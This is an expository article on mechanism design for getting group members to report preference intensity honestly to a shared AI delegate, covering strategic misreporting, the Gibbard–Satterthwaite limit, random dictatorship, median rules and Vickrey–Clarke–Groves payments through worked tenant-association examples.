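# Truthful reporting of preference intensity: priced mechanisms and quadratic voting

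## Why members exaggerate to a shared delegate

Truthful reporting of preference intensity is the problem of getting people to state honestly how much they care about a joint decision, as well as which outcome they prefer. It arises whenever a group acts through one representative. For example, a tenants' association might want both lower rent and faster repairs from its landlord. Its members weigh the two differently, but they share one negotiator, who must know how much of one they would give up for the other. Only the members can provide this information, and each knows that her answer will affect the result.

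The negotiator here is a *delegate*, a single agent (in this case an AI system) that acts for the whole group based on its members' reports. People already let software act on their stated wishes. In *When Is Delegated Play Truthful?*, Dube (2026) gives the examples of advertisers who use automated bidders and users who hand tasks to language-model agents, and asks when such a person benefits from reporting honestly to her own proxy. Dube's answer is that she gains nothing by lying exactly when no other report would lead the proxy to a response that is better for her. A delegate that adds up the wishes of several people will usually fail that test for at least one of them, because the members disagree.

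*Mechanism design*, a branch of economics that Leonid Hurwicz began in 1960, studies such problems in general. Hurwicz defined a mechanism as a system in which participants send messages and a fixed rule assigns an outcome to every combination of messages. *The Prize in Economic Sciences 2007* (Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, 2007), a public guide to the prize that Hurwicz shared with Eric Maskin and Roger Myerson, gives everyday examples of the problem: some insurers claim that their costs are high, some people who benefit from a joint project claim to benefit little, and some well-insured workers claim to be sick.

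People also misdescribe their preferences without meaning to. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026) reports an experiment in which about three-quarters of the subjects conveyed their preferences to an AI agent at least as well through their choices as through a stated description. Mechanism design does little to correct such errors, because it deals with members who know what they want and have a reason to misreport it.

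### Ranking outcomes and saying by how much

A delegate can learn from a ranking that a member prefers rejecting a deal to accepting it, but not how strongly she prefers it, which is her *preference intensity*. Ratings include that information, but they also let one voter outweigh many. *Are Condorcet and minimax voting systems the best?* (2018) gives an example in which 99 voters rate two candidates from 0 to 100 and the higher total wins. Ninety-eight of them rate A one point above B. The last voter gives A zero and B 100, so B wins by two points. If that voter's preference really is a hundred times stronger than anyone else's, B may be the right choice. But a voter who barely prefers B can submit the same ballot, and whoever counts the votes can't tell the two voters apart.

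To compare one member's strength of feeling with another's, the delegate needs a common yardstick, and the usual choice is money. Money has a further use, as the computer scientist Nisan, in *Introduction to Mechanism Design (for Computer Scientists)*, notes: participants can hand it to one another. A *transfer* is a payment to or from a member, in money or in another unit that all members value. *Quasi-linear utility* is the assumption that a member's welfare is her value for the decision minus what she pays, in the same unit:

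$$u_i = v_i(d) - t_i$$

Here $v_i(d)$ is what decision $d$ is worth to member $i$, and $t_i$ is her payment, which is negative if she receives money. For example, a member who values a deal at 50 and pays 12 towards it has a net gain of 38.

Nisan considers the assumption fairly reasonable in many circumstances. But it rules out any effect of a member's wealth on what the decision is worth to her, and it treats a unit of money as worth the same to every member. This restriction matters in an association with rich and poor tenants, since a rich tenant may offer 50 for something that matters less to her than it does to a neighbour who can offer only 10.

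When values are in a common unit, a natural target for the group is the *efficient decision*, the one that maximises the sum of the members' true values, before payments. An efficient decision need not be fair, and it can leave most members worse off, as the first example shows.

### Example A: a deal to accept or reject

The landlord offers a package, and the delegate must accept or reject it. Rejection is worth 0 to everyone. Ana values acceptance at +50, Ben at −30 and Chloe at −10. These values sum to +10, so accepting is efficient, but a majority vote would reject the package because Ben and Chloe oppose it.

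Suppose instead that the delegate asks members for their values, adds up the answers, and accepts if the total is positive, without charging anyone. If Ana and Chloe answer honestly, their reports come to +40, and any number below −40 from Ben makes the delegate reject the deal. If he says −1,000, the total is −960, and he avoids a loss of 30. Chloe could also block the deal with any number below −20 if Ana and Ben answered honestly.

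Ben can do this without knowing anything about the others. He wants rejection, and a more negative report can only make it more likely. *Why Condorcet Consistency is Essential* (2017) makes the same point about elections in which voters rate two candidates. A voter can give the favourite the highest rating and the rival the lowest without ever hurting the favourite's chances, and without guessing how others will vote. In the paper's example, six such voters out of 99 are enough to overturn a landslide.

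Simple payments can change the direction in which members lie, but they don't remove the incentive. Under quasi-linear utility, Ana could buy the others' consent by paying Ben 30 and Chloe 10, so that they break even and she keeps 10. But if the delegate bases Ben's compensation on his report, Ben does better to claim a loss of 39. The total is still positive, so the deal goes through, and he receives 9 more than he loses. If the delegate instead charges Ana whatever she reports, she has a motive to understate her gain. An honest report of 50 leaves her with nothing, while a report of 41 still outweighs the others' 40 and leaves her 9. The economist Paul Samuelson had this second case in mind in 1954, when he conjectured that no mechanism could supply shared goods at a fully efficient level, because people would send "false signals" of low interest. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences'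 *Mechanism Design Theory* (2007) treats his remark as the conjecture that the later theory made precise. Payments can make honesty the best choice, but the amount has to depend on something other than the payer's own report.

A member is *pivotal* if her report changes the decision. When everyone in this example reports honestly, Ana is pivotal, because without her report the total is −40 and the delegate rejects. Ben and Chloe are not pivotal, because the delegate still accepts without either one's report.

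### Example B: an exchange rate to choose

Often the group cannot wait to vote on a finished deal and has to give the delegate an *exchange rate* in advance, meaning how many units of one value it would accept for giving up one unit of another. For example, five members might have ideal rates of 1, 1, 2, 3 and 8. Each member's loss is the squared distance between her ideal rate and the rate the delegate uses, so she loses 4 if the rate is two units off and 25 if it is five units off.

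The efficient rate minimises the total loss $\sum_i (r - a_i)^2$, where $r$ is the rate and $a_i$ is member $i$'s ideal. Setting the derivative to zero gives the mean of the ideals, $15/5 = 3$. *Collective intelligence through aggregation* (Dietrich and List, 2026) notes that minimising the sum of squared distances gives the mean, while minimising the sum of absolute distances gives the median, which is 2 here.

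Now suppose the delegate asks each member for their ideal rate and uses the average of the answers. The other four members report honestly, and their reports sum to 7. If the member whose ideal rate is 8 reports $x$, the delegate's rate is $(7 + x)/5$. She reports 33 to make this equal 8.

| Member's ideal rate | Loss if all are honest (rate 3) | Loss if the last member reports 33 (rate 8) |
|---|---|---|
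| 1 | 4 | 49 |
| 1 | 4 | 49 |
| 2 | 1 | 36 |
| 3 | 0 | 25 |
| 8 | 25 | 0 |
| Total | 34 | 159 |

She is better off by 25, and the others are worse off by 150. In any group of $n$, a member with ideal $a$ who expects the others' reports to sum to $S$ can make the average equal $a$ by reporting $na - S$, provided the delegate accepts any number. Dietrich and List show that anyone who finds the average too high or too low can manipulate it, pulling it towards her own view by understating or overstating.

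Limits on what members can report reduce the effect but do not remove it. *A Social Choice Analysis of Optimism's Retroactive Project Funding* (2025) gives an example in which two voters divide a budget between two projects. One wants shares of 0.75 and 0.25, the other wants 0 and 1, and the average is 0.375 and 0.625. If the first voter claims to want everything for the first project, the average moves to an even split, and her distance from her true wish (the sum of the two gaps) falls from 0.75 to 0.5. The same thing can happen when people rate a language model's answers to train it. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) describes an evaluator who thinks a response deserves 3 out of 10 and suspects that two others will give it 6. If the system averages the ratings, the result is 5 when the evaluator reports 3 honestly, but reporting 0 lowers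 it to 4.

Exaggerating in Example B takes more knowledge than in Example A because the member with ideal 8 can overshoot. If she reported 1,000, the rate would be above 200, which is far worse for her than the honest result. To hit 8 exactly, she must know that the other reports sum to 7. But she can gain by overstating a little if she is fairly sure that the average will otherwise fall short of 8. Dietrich and List add that whether people act on such an opportunity depends on how much they know about the others' judgments and on whether they care about being truthful as well as about the outcome. So free reports will not always be false, but the delegate cannot tell which ones are.

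### How strong a guarantee of honesty

Economists distinguish several senses in which honesty can be a member's best choice. The most demanding is that a mechanism be *strategyproof*: honest reporting is a best choice for each member whatever the others report. Write $d(r_i, r_{-i})$ for the decision and $t_i(r_i, r_{-i})$ for member $i$'s payment when she reports $r_i$ and the others report $r_{-i}$. The condition is then

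$$v_i(d(v_i, r_{-i})) - t_i(v_i, r_{-i}) \;\ge\; v_i(d(r_i, r_{-i})) - t_i(r_i, r_{-i})$$

for every true value $v_i$, every false report $r_i$ and every set of reports by the others. A member of such a group has no use for information about her neighbours. Majority voting between two options is strategyproof, but it ignores intensity, and with three or more options, rules without payments run into severe limits.

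A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of choices from which no member gains by deviating alone. Honest reporting by everyone may be an equilibrium, in which case each member does best by being honest as long as the others are. In Example A, where the delegate adds up free reports, there is no equilibrium if members may name any number, because the losing side can always name a larger one. If reports must fall between −100 and 100, there is an equilibrium in which Ana reports 100, Ben and Chloe each report −100, and the delegate rejects the proposal. The reports then carry no information about intensity, and the result is the same as a majority vote.

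In Example B, the resting point depends on the scale, even when the members' preferences stay the same. Suppose the members know one another's ideals and the delegate accepts rates from 0 to 20. The member with ideal 8 reports 20, the other four report 0, and the average is 4. No member can do better by changing only their own report, because the four want a lower rate and the fifth a higher one, but each is already at the end of the scale. With a scale from 0 to 40, the fifth member reports 40 and the rate is 8, her ideal. With a scale from 0 to 10, the reports settle at 0, 0, 0, 5 and 10, and the rate is 3, which happens to be the efficient one.

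A mechanism is *Bayesian incentive compatible* if honesty is each member's best strategy on average, provided the others are honest and everyone has correct shared beliefs. Members have such beliefs when they all know how likely each set of values is among their fellows, even though they don't know the actual values. A member may still regret her honesty once she sees what the others reported. This guarantee is weaker than strategyproofness and therefore easier to provide. As the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences explains, the incentives have to work only on average, whereas strategyproofness requires them to work for every possible set of reports.

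The *revelation principle* connects this to mechanisms in which members do something other than report their preferences, such as bidding or buying votes. If a mechanism produces an outcome in equilibrium, there is another mechanism that asks members for their preferences and produces the same outcome in an equilibrium where they answer honestly. This works because the delegate strategizes on each member's behalf. It uses her honest report to compute the message she would have sent under the original rules, then applies those rules.

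Allan Gibbard formulated the first version of the revelation principle in 1973, and several economists, including Myerson, extended it to the Bayesian case later that decade. In Example B with the 0-to-20 scale, for example, the delegate could ask members for their true ideals, work out that four would have said 0 and the fifth 20, and average those numbers. No member could then gain by lying, but the rate would still be 4, so honest reports alone do not guarantee an efficient decision.

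The principle does not guarantee that honesty is the only equilibrium of the new mechanism, and the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences warns that participants might end up in a worse one. It also requires that members can count on the delegate to apply the rule it has published. Dube describes this commitment as standard in mechanism design and assumes it throughout.

### Four questions for every mechanism

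A mechanism may be strategyproof, or it may offer only an honest Nash equilibrium or Bayesian incentive compatibility. The weaker the guarantee, the more members have to know or believe about one another before they can safely report honestly.

The benchmark for judging a decision is the efficient choice, which is to accept in Example A and to set a rate of 3 in Example B. A delegate that ignores all reports and always rejects is useless, even though it gives nobody a reason to lie.

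*Budget balance* means that payments among the members sum to exactly zero, as when Ana pays 40 and Ben and Chloe receive it. Some mechanisms collect more than they pay out, leaving a *surplus* that the delegate cannot return to the members without spoiling their incentives. Others avoid money and give each member *voice credits*, a fixed allowance of artificial currency that she can spend only on votes.

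The definitions of honesty above all concern one member who acts alone. Members can also engage in *collusion*, which means coordinating their reports or votes for joint gain. A participant can also use *false identities* by running several accounts that the delegate counts as separate members, which computer scientists also call a Sybil attack. Such an attack can manipulate even a strategyproof rule. In a majority vote on Example A, Ana loses by two to one, but if she registers two more accounts, she wins by three to two.

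## What can be learned without payments: the Gibbard–Satterthwaite limit

A majority vote between two options gives the three tenants of Example A no reason to lie. Suppose the landlord would also agree to a smaller package, so the delegate must choose between the full offer, the smaller package and rejection. Allan Gibbard in 1973 and Mark Satterthwaite in 1975 independently proved that almost no strategyproof rules remain once there is a third option. Michael Dummett and Robin Farquharson had already written in 1961 that a voting procedure in which insincere voting never helps the voter seemed unlikely to exist.

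### The theorem and a proof

*Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance* (Gibbard, 1977) states the limit exactly for rules that ask members to rank the outcomes and then select one without using chance. Under any such rule, either some member can sometimes gain by misreporting her ranking, or one member is a dictator who always gets her favourite among the possible outcomes, or no more than two outcomes can ever result.

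The theorem requires at least three outcomes that can actually win, so adding options that can never win does not affect whether it applies. It also requires that members be free to rank the options in any order, and that the rule settle ties without chance, because breaking a tie by coin toss makes the result a lottery.

A proof by Salvador Barberà and Bezalel Peleg is short enough to follow in the case of two people, Ana and Ben, whose rankings contain no ties. Suppose that the rule is strategyproof and that at least three outcomes are attainable. For any given report by Ana, Ben's *menu* is the set of outcomes he can bring about by changing his own report.

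1. When Ben reports honestly, he gets his favourite outcome on the menu. Otherwise he would submit the report that leads to it. The same is true of Ana and her menu.
2. Ana's favourite attainable outcome, $x$, is always on Ben's menu. Some pair of reports leads to $x$. If Ben submits his half of that pair, $x$ is on Ana's menu, and by step 1 she gets it by being honest. So Ben can bring about $x$ while Ana reports honestly.
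3. Ben's menu depends only on the outcome that Ana puts first. Suppose two rankings that both begin with $x$ gave him different menus, and $z$ were on the first menu but not the second. If Ben ranks $z$ first and $x$ second, the result is $z$ under Ana's first ranking and $x$ under her second. When the first is her true ranking, she gains by submitting the second.
4. The menu is either $x$ alone or every attainable outcome. Suppose it contained $x$ and $y$ but not $z$. Let Ana rank $x$ first and $z$ above $y$, and let Ben rank $z$ first and $y$ second. Honest reports lead to $y$. If Ana claims that $z$ is her favourite, step 2 puts $z$ on Ben's menu and he gets it, which she prefers to $y$.
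5. The menu cannot switch between these two forms. Suppose it were $x$ alone when Ana puts $x$ first, but everything when she puts $y$ first. Let her true order be $y$, $x$, $z$, and let Ben's favourite be $z$. Honesty leads to $z$, while claiming $x$ as her favourite gets her $x$.

So Ben's menu either always contains only Ana's favourite, which makes Ana the dictator, or always contains every option, which makes Ben the dictator. Induction on the number of members extends the result to larger groups.

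Steps 4 and 5 both need a third outcome. With only two, the delegate could use the rule "accept unless both object". Under this rule, Ben's menu contains only acceptance if Ana is in favour and both outcomes if she objects, yet neither can gain by lying.

### Ballots that ask for intensities

The limit applies to rules that ask for ratings as well as to ranked ballots, although people sometimes claim otherwise. Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem, a different result, covers only rules that use nothing but rankings. Vlek (2009), in *Allan Gibbard*, a set of lecture slides on Gibbard's 1973 paper, explains that the paper's main theorem concerns *game forms*, meaning any scheme in which the outcome depends on actions that individuals choose, such as ranking, rating or distributing points. Gibbard called a game form *straightforward* if every member has, for each ranking of the outcomes she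 might hold, an action that serves her at least as well as any other, whatever the others do. He proved that every straightforward game form with at least three possible outcomes is dictatorial, and the theorem about ranked ballots follows as a corollary.

Suppose the delegate asks for ratings from 0 to 10 and picks the outcome with the highest total. The first row below gives Ana's honest ratings, and the other rows give two possible sums of Ben's and Chloe's ratings.

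| | Full offer | Smaller package | Rejection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana's honest ratings | 10 | 6 | 0 |
| Ben and Chloe, case 1 | 5 | 10 | 12 |
| Ben and Chloe, case 2 | 0 | 8 | 15 |

In case 1, if Ana votes honestly, the smaller package wins with 16 points. She can get the full offer instead by rating the smaller package below 5. In case 2, if she votes honestly, rejection wins by 15 to 14. She cannot get the full offer, and she can get the smaller package only by rating it above 7. No single ballot is best in both cases, so she has to guess how the others will vote.

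Vlek notes that members may still report honestly out of ignorance or integrity, but a delegate can't safely rely on their ignorance if they can discuss the vote or ask software for advice. The same limit applies to people who rate a language model's answers to train it.

A strategyproof rule that involves neither chance nor payments cannot use intensities. Suppose Ana has the same strict ranking in two situations but different strengths of preference, and the other reports stay fixed. If the delegate chose $a$ in one situation and $b$ in the other, she would prefer the same one of these outcomes in both. In the situation where honesty gave her the worse outcome, she would get the better one by reporting her intensities from the other situation. So the delegate must choose the same outcome in both.

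With two outcomes, letting the delegate randomize does not help. Let $p(w)$ be the probability that the delegate accepts the deal when Ana reports a value of $w$ and the others' reports stay fixed. If her true value is $v$, her expected gain from reporting $w$ is $v\,p(w)$. For any two positive values $v$ and $v'$, Ana will report $v$ honestly only if $p(v) \ge p(v')$, and $v'$ honestly only if $p(v') \ge p(v)$, so the two probabilities must be equal. The same reasoning, with the inequalities reversed, covers any two negative values. The delegate can therefore respond only to whether Ana is for or against the deal.

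In Example A, rejection would be efficient if Ana's value were +35 instead of +50, because the total would then be −5. Any strategyproof rule without payments must accept with the same probability in both cases, because Ana benefits from a higher probability of acceptance however mild her preference, and she gives up nothing to get it. She would give something up if she had to pay money or spread a fixed allowance of votes over many decisions.

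### Lotteries and random dictatorship

With three or more outcomes, randomness allows some new strategyproof rules. Zeckhauser (1973), in *Voting Systems, Honest Preferences and Pareto Optimality*, describes a "random dictator system" in which each voter writes down one candidate, an official draws one ballot at random, and the candidate on it wins. A voter has no reason to name anyone but her favourite, because her ballot matters only if it is drawn.

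In another of Gibbard's examples, the delegate collects complete rankings, draws two outcomes at random, and uses the rankings to hold a majority vote between them. A false ranking can affect the result only by making a member's vote count for the outcome she likes less. Gibbard offered this rule as a counterexample to Zeckhauser's suggestion that only variants of the random dictator system could elicit honest rankings.

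He then proved that every strategyproof rule based on rankings is a mixture of two kinds of scheme, with probabilities that do not depend on the ballots. A *unilateral* scheme responds to only one member's ballot, while a *duple* scheme allows only two outcomes, chosen in advance, to win. Both can be very wasteful. For example, the draw from a hat may leave out an outcome that everyone ranks first.

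To rule out such waste, one can require that an outcome never wins if everybody ranks some other outcome above it. With three or more outcomes, the only strategyproof rules that meet this requirement are *random dictatorships*, in which each member has a fixed probability of being the one who decides. Brandl (2015) observes in *The Impossibility of Extending Random Dictatorship to Weak Preferences* that only one of these rules treats all members equally, the one that gives each member the same chance of being dictator. A stricter standard requires that the rule never produce a lottery if every member would prefer another lottery. Gibbard showed that the only strategyproof rules that meet this standard are ordinary dictatorships.

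Lotteries seem to offer a way to learn more than rankings. The delegate could let Ana choose between the smaller package for certain and a lottery with equal chances of the full offer and rejection. She will choose the certain package if it is worth more to her than the average of the other two, and she has no reason to lie because she receives what she picks. So her choice reveals something about intensity. But under this rule the full offer never has more than an even chance of winning, even when all three tenants rank it first.

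Aanund Hylland proved in 1980 that this drawback is unavoidable. His paper remained unpublished, but *Strategy-proof Cardinal Decision Schemes* (Dutta, Peters and Sen, 2005) gives a simpler proof. The proof covers rules that receive each member's *cardinal utilities*, which rate every outcome on a scale from 0 for her worst to 1 for her best. The rule may turn these numbers into any lottery. It has to satisfy only *unanimity*, which means that an outcome wins for certain if everyone likes it best. With three or more outcomes, the strategyproof rules that satisfy unanimity are exactly the random dictatorships, which use only each member's favourite.

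Dutta and colleagues illustrate a drawback of random dictatorship with an example of 1,000 voters and 1,001 outcomes. Each voter has a different favourite, and all share the same second choice. This shared choice looks like an excellent compromise, but random dictatorship can never select it. In Example B, drawing one of the five members at random gives a rate of 1, 1, 2, 3 or 8. The total losses at these rates are 54, 54, 39, 34 and 159, so the expected loss is 68, twice the loss at the efficient rate.

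Hylland's theorem does not hold if the values a member assigns to any two outcomes must be either equal or at least some minimum amount apart on her scale. For this case, Dutta and colleagues construct a rule that satisfies unanimity and strategyproofness without being a random dictatorship. But as the minimum shrinks towards zero, any sequence of such rules approaches random dictatorship wherever it converges. Other extensions preserve the theorem's conclusion. *Strategy-Proof Probabilistic Social Choice Correspondences under Conditional Expected Utility* (2026) extends it to rules that use chance to select a set of outcomes instead of a single one.

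### Preferences along a line

These theorems assume that a member might hold any preferences. Payments work because that assumption no longer holds. If an outcome includes what each member pays, quasi-linear utility means that nobody would rather pay more for the same decision. But some problems restrict preferences even without payments.

In 1948 the economist Duncan Black described *single-peaked* preferences, in which outcomes lie along a line and each member likes outcomes less the further they are from her ideal point in either direction. Members' preferences over the exchange rate in Example B are single-peaked, since each member's loss grows with the distance from her ideal rate.

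The delegate can then use the median. With ideals of 1, 1, 2, 3 and 8, the rate is 2. If the member with ideal 8 reports 33 or 1,000, the median is still 2. She and the member with ideal 3 could change it only by reporting less than 2, which would move the rate further from what they want. The two members with ideal 1 could only raise it, also away from their ideal, and the member with ideal 2 already has the rate she wants. So the median is strategyproof here, and the delegate can accept numbers of any size.

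In 1980, Hervé Moulin identified all the strategyproof rules that ask only for ideal points, treat all members alike, and never choose a point when another would suit everybody better. For $n$ members, they are exactly the rules that add $n-1$ fixed votes, often called *phantom votes*, and take the median of all $2n-1$ numbers. With five members, putting two phantoms at the bottom of the scale and two at the top gives the ordinary median. The group can favour some rates over others by moving the phantoms, but it must fix them before it sees any reports.

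Phantoms also explain the odd results of averaging in Example B. When the delegate averaged free reports on a scale from 0 to 20, everyone exaggerated and the resulting rate was 4. Phantoms at 4, 8, 12 and 16 divide that scale into five equal parts, and the median of these four numbers and the five true ideals is also 4. Dividing the scales from 0 to 40 and from 0 to 10 in the same way gives medians of 8 and 3, which also match the equilibrium rates. So when the members know one another's ideals, averaging their reports gives the same result as a median rule whose phantoms depend on the arbitrary length of the scale.

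This escape is less useful when the group cares about more than two values. With three values, the delegate needs two exchange rates, so the outcomes no longer lie on a line. The delegate can take the median for each rate separately if each member's loss is the sum of separate losses on the two rates. Kim Border and James Jordan showed that if an error in one rate may change how much an error in the other matters, any strategyproof rule that respects unanimity is dictatorial, even if all losses are quadratic.

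With an odd number of members, the median would also defeat any other rate in a majority vote, which makes it a *Condorcet winner*. *Strategyproof Social Decision Schemes on Super Condorcet Domains* (Brandt, 2023) examines all combinations of preferences for which a Condorcet winner exists. For an odd number of voters, choosing that winner is strategyproof for all of these combinations. The only other strategyproof rules that allow every outcome to win for certain under some set of preferences are dictatorships and random mixtures of dictatorships with the Condorcet rule. Brandt also finds that this range of preferences essentially cannot be widened without returning to random dictatorship. The Condorcet rule still takes no account of how much members care, because the winner depends only on how many of them prefer one outcome to another.

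### What ignoring intensity costs

In Example B as it stands, the median does little harm: the total loss is 39 at the median rate of 2, against 34 at the efficient rate of 3. But suppose the member with ideal 8 cares ten times as much as the others, so her loss is ten times the squared distance. The efficient rate becomes $(7 + 80)/14$, or about 6.2, with a total loss of about 114. The median is still 2, where the total loss is now 363. She has no way to tell the delegate that she cares more than her neighbours do.

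Computer scientists use a rule's *distortion* to measure how bad such losses can get. In the *metric* version, members and outcomes are points in a space, and members prefer outcomes closer to them. Distortion is the largest possible ratio of the members' total distance from the chosen outcome to their total distance from the best outcome, the one that minimizes this total. Suppose 50 members prefer A, 50 prefer B, and the delegate knows only this and chooses A. A's supporters may be almost indifferent, each at a distance of about 1 from both outcomes, while B's supporters are at a distance of 0 from B and 2 from A. The total distance is then about 150 from A and 50 from B, a ratio of 3. If the delegate chooses B, swapping the names in the example gives the same ratio.

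Abbaszadeh, Ansarifar and colleagues (2026), in *Metric Distortion with Preference Intensities*, report that earlier researchers showed that no deterministic rule for ranked ballots can guarantee a ratio below 3, and that a rule called Plurality Matching achieves 3. They study a ballot on which members can also mark a preference between neighbouring outcomes in their ranking as strong. A preference counts as strong if the distance to the better outcome is at most $\alpha$ times the distance to the worse one, with $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. With $\alpha = 1/2$, B's supporters in the example would mark their preference as strong and A's would not, so the delegate could see that B is the better choice.

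If members mark every strong preference and no others, Abbaszadeh and colleagues can design a rule with a distortion below 3, and well below it when everyone has a strong preference near the top of her ranking. The improvement has limits. For $m$ outcomes, no deterministic rule that uses these ballots can guarantee a ratio below

$$1 + 2\max\left(\alpha,\; \frac{1-\alpha^{\lfloor m/2\rfloor}}{1+\alpha^{\lfloor m/2\rfloor}}\right)$$

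where $\lfloor m/2\rfloor$ is half of $m$, rounded down. With $\alpha = 1/2$, this is 2 for two outcomes and about 2.9 for ten. They also calculate a "price of ignoring intensities", the loss from using plain rankings when the marks are available. Their formula puts it at 2.1 or more for two outcomes and 2.8 or more for ten, again with $\alpha = 1/2$.

These figures assume that the marks are accurate. If members may leave strong preferences unmarked, the best guarantee returns to 3, because they might mark nothing. Members who want to win are more likely to overuse the marks. A's lukewarm supporters can mark their preference as strong without penalty, and the delegate then sees 50 against 50 again and cannot tell the sides apart. A deterministic strategyproof rule without payments cannot respond to the marks at all, so the group has to accept the worse outcomes that can result from ignoring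 them.

The estimate also depends on how one models welfare. Another common approach assumes that each member has the same fixed total of satisfaction, divided among the outcomes. As Abbaszadeh and colleagues recount, the best deterministic rule for ranked ballots can then fall short of the optimum by a factor that grows with the square of the number of outcomes. Asking each member for one number in addition to her ranking reduces this to a factor proportional to the number of outcomes, and a modest number of further questions reduces it to a constant. A little information about intensity can therefore improve the result greatly, provided that members answer honestly.

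The ratio stays at 3 because distances limit how strongly any member can prefer one outcome to another. A member's costs for two outcomes can differ by at most the distance between those outcomes, which is the same for everyone. Example A has no such limit. If acceptance were worth 50,000 to Ana, a majority vote would still reject the deal, even though accepting it would leave Ben and Chloe with a combined loss of only 40.

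## Payments that make honesty the best report: Vickrey, Clarke and Groves

A strategyproof delegate has to treat Ana the same way whether acceptance is worth 35 or 50 to her, unless it can charge her a price that depends only on the other members' reports. William Vickrey worked out this idea for auctions in 1961, Edward Clarke applied it to public goods in 1971, and Theodore Groves described the general scheme in 1973. Economists call the family *Vickrey–Clarke–Groves* (VCG) mechanisms.

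### From auctions to group decisions

In Vickrey's auction, each bidder submits one sealed bid, and the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. Suppose a painting is worth 50 to Ana and her strongest rival bids 40. If she bids 50, she wins and gains 10. A bid of 45 or 500 would give her the same result, and a bid below 40 would lose her the painting. If the rival bids 60 instead, Ana could win only by paying 60 for something worth 50 to her. So she can bid 50 without guessing what anyone else will do. If winners paid their own bids, she would want to bid just above 40, and she would have to guess her rival's bid to do so.

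If the rival bid honestly, 40 is also what he loses because Ana took part, since he would have won the painting without her. Clarke applied the same idea to decisions that affect everybody. A member pays only if her report changes the group's decision, and she pays what the change costs the others. Economists call this *Clarke's rule* or the *pivotal mechanism*. Groves started from a firm whose branch managers send information to headquarters. A manager has no reason to mislead headquarters if his reward depends on the other branches' results as much as on his own.

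### The general scheme

Let $r_j(d)$ be the value that member $j$ reports for decision $d$. The delegate chooses the decision $d^*$ with the highest reported total, and member $i$ pays

$$t_i = h_i(r_{-i}) - \sum_{j \ne i} r_j(d^*)$$

In other words, each member receives the others' reported value of the decision and pays $h_i$, an amount that may depend on the others' reports but not on her own. Her welfare is then

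$$u_i = \Big[\,v_i(d^*) + \sum_{j \ne i} r_j(d^*)\Big] - h_i(r_{-i})$$

She cannot affect $h_i$, so she wants the delegate to choose the decision that maximises the bracket. The delegate maximises $r_i(d) + \sum_{j \ne i} r_j(d)$, which equals the bracket if she reports her true values. An honest report therefore leads to the best decision for her whatever the others report, so the scheme is strategyproof. If everyone is honest, the decision is also efficient.

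The simplest choice is to set $h_i$ to zero. In Example A, Ana would then pay 40, while Ben would receive 40 (Ana's 50 minus Chloe's 10) and Chloe would receive 20. All three would report honestly, but the delegate would have to cover the shortfall of 20.

Clarke's rule sets $h_i$ to the highest total that the other members could have had if the delegate had ignored member $i$:

$$t_i = \max_d \sum_{j \ne i} r_j(d) \;-\; \sum_{j \ne i} r_j(d^*)$$

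The first term is never smaller than the second, so no payment is negative. Pram and Schipper (2025) note in *Efficient Mechanisms under Unawareness* that a delegate using Clarke's rule therefore never runs a deficit.

### Clarke's rule in Example A

| Member | Value of acceptance | Total of the other two | Payment | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | +50 | −40 | 40 | +10 |
| Ben | −30 | +40 | 0 | −30 |
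| Chloe | −10 | +20 | 0 | −10 |

Only Ana is pivotal, so only she pays. Her price is 40, the total that rejection would have saved Ben and Chloe. The delegate cannot use this money to compensate them, because that would again reward them for inflating their losses. What else it can do with the 40 is a separate problem.

Ben can still block the deal by exaggerating, but that would now make him pivotal. Acceptance is worth 40 to the other two combined, so he would pay 40 to avoid a loss of 30. If Chloe did the same, she would pay 20 to avoid a loss of 10.

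Ana's intensity now matters too. If acceptance were worth only 35 to her, an honest report would bring the total to −5, and the delegate would correctly reject the deal. She could still get it by claiming 50, but she would pay 40 for something worth 35. When acceptance is worth 50 to her, any report above 40 has the same effect as an honest one, so she loses nothing by saying 41 or 5,000.

### Clarke's rule in Example B

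In Example B, a member's value for a rate is minus her squared distance from it. If the delegate ignored member $i$, it would choose the mean of the other ideals, $m_{-i}$. Moving the rate from there to the overall mean $m$ raises the others' total loss by $(n-1)(m - m_{-i})^2$. Since $m - m_{-i} = (a_i - m)/(n-1)$, the payment is

$$t_i = \frac{(a_i - m)^2}{n-1}$$

With five members, each pays a quarter of her squared distance from the mean.

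| Member's ideal rate | Mean of the other four | Loss at rate 3 | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.5 | 4 | 1 |
| 1 | 3.5 | 4 | 1 |
| 2 | 3.25 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 8 | 1.75 | 25 | 6.25 |
| Total | | 34 | 8.5 |

The member with ideal 8 could previously report 33 and get her ideal rate without paying anything. Under Clarke's rule, she would pay $(33-8)^2/4 = 156.25$ for the same report, whereas an honest report leaves her with a loss of 25 and a payment of 6.25, or 31.25 in total. Small exaggerations don't help either. If she reports 9, the rate rises to 3.2 and her loss falls by 1.96, but her payment rises by 2.16.

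A member's payment depends on how far her report moves the rate and how much that increases the others' losses, not on how unusual her opinion is. Suppose the delegate also asks members how much they care, as a weight that multiplies the squared distance, and uses the weighted mean. If the member with ideal 3 cares ten times as much as anyone else, she still pays nothing, because the other four ideals already average 3 and her report doesn't move the rate. If instead the member with ideal 8 cares ten times as much, the rate rises to about 6.2 and she pays about 80. She prefers this to claiming an ordinary weight. Her loss plus payment is about 112, whereas with an ordinary weight she would pay only 6.25 but suffer a loss of 250. If she had an ordinary weight and claimed ten, her loss plus payment would rise from 31 to about 83.

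Clarke's rule can therefore elicit the intensity of preferences, which the median doesn't measure. The price is based on what the others give up, so someone with a strong view that agrees with theirs pays nothing.

### Why an efficient delegate has no other choice

Jerry Green and Jean-Jacques Laffont proved in 1977 that if members may hold any values for the possible decisions, every mechanism that is both efficient and strategyproof is a Groves scheme. Bengt Holmström showed in 1979 that the same holds when the possible values are more restricted, if they are *smoothly connected*, meaning that a member's values could change gradually from any possible set to any other without passing through an impossible one. Example B meets this condition, since an ideal rate can change gradually from 1 to 8.

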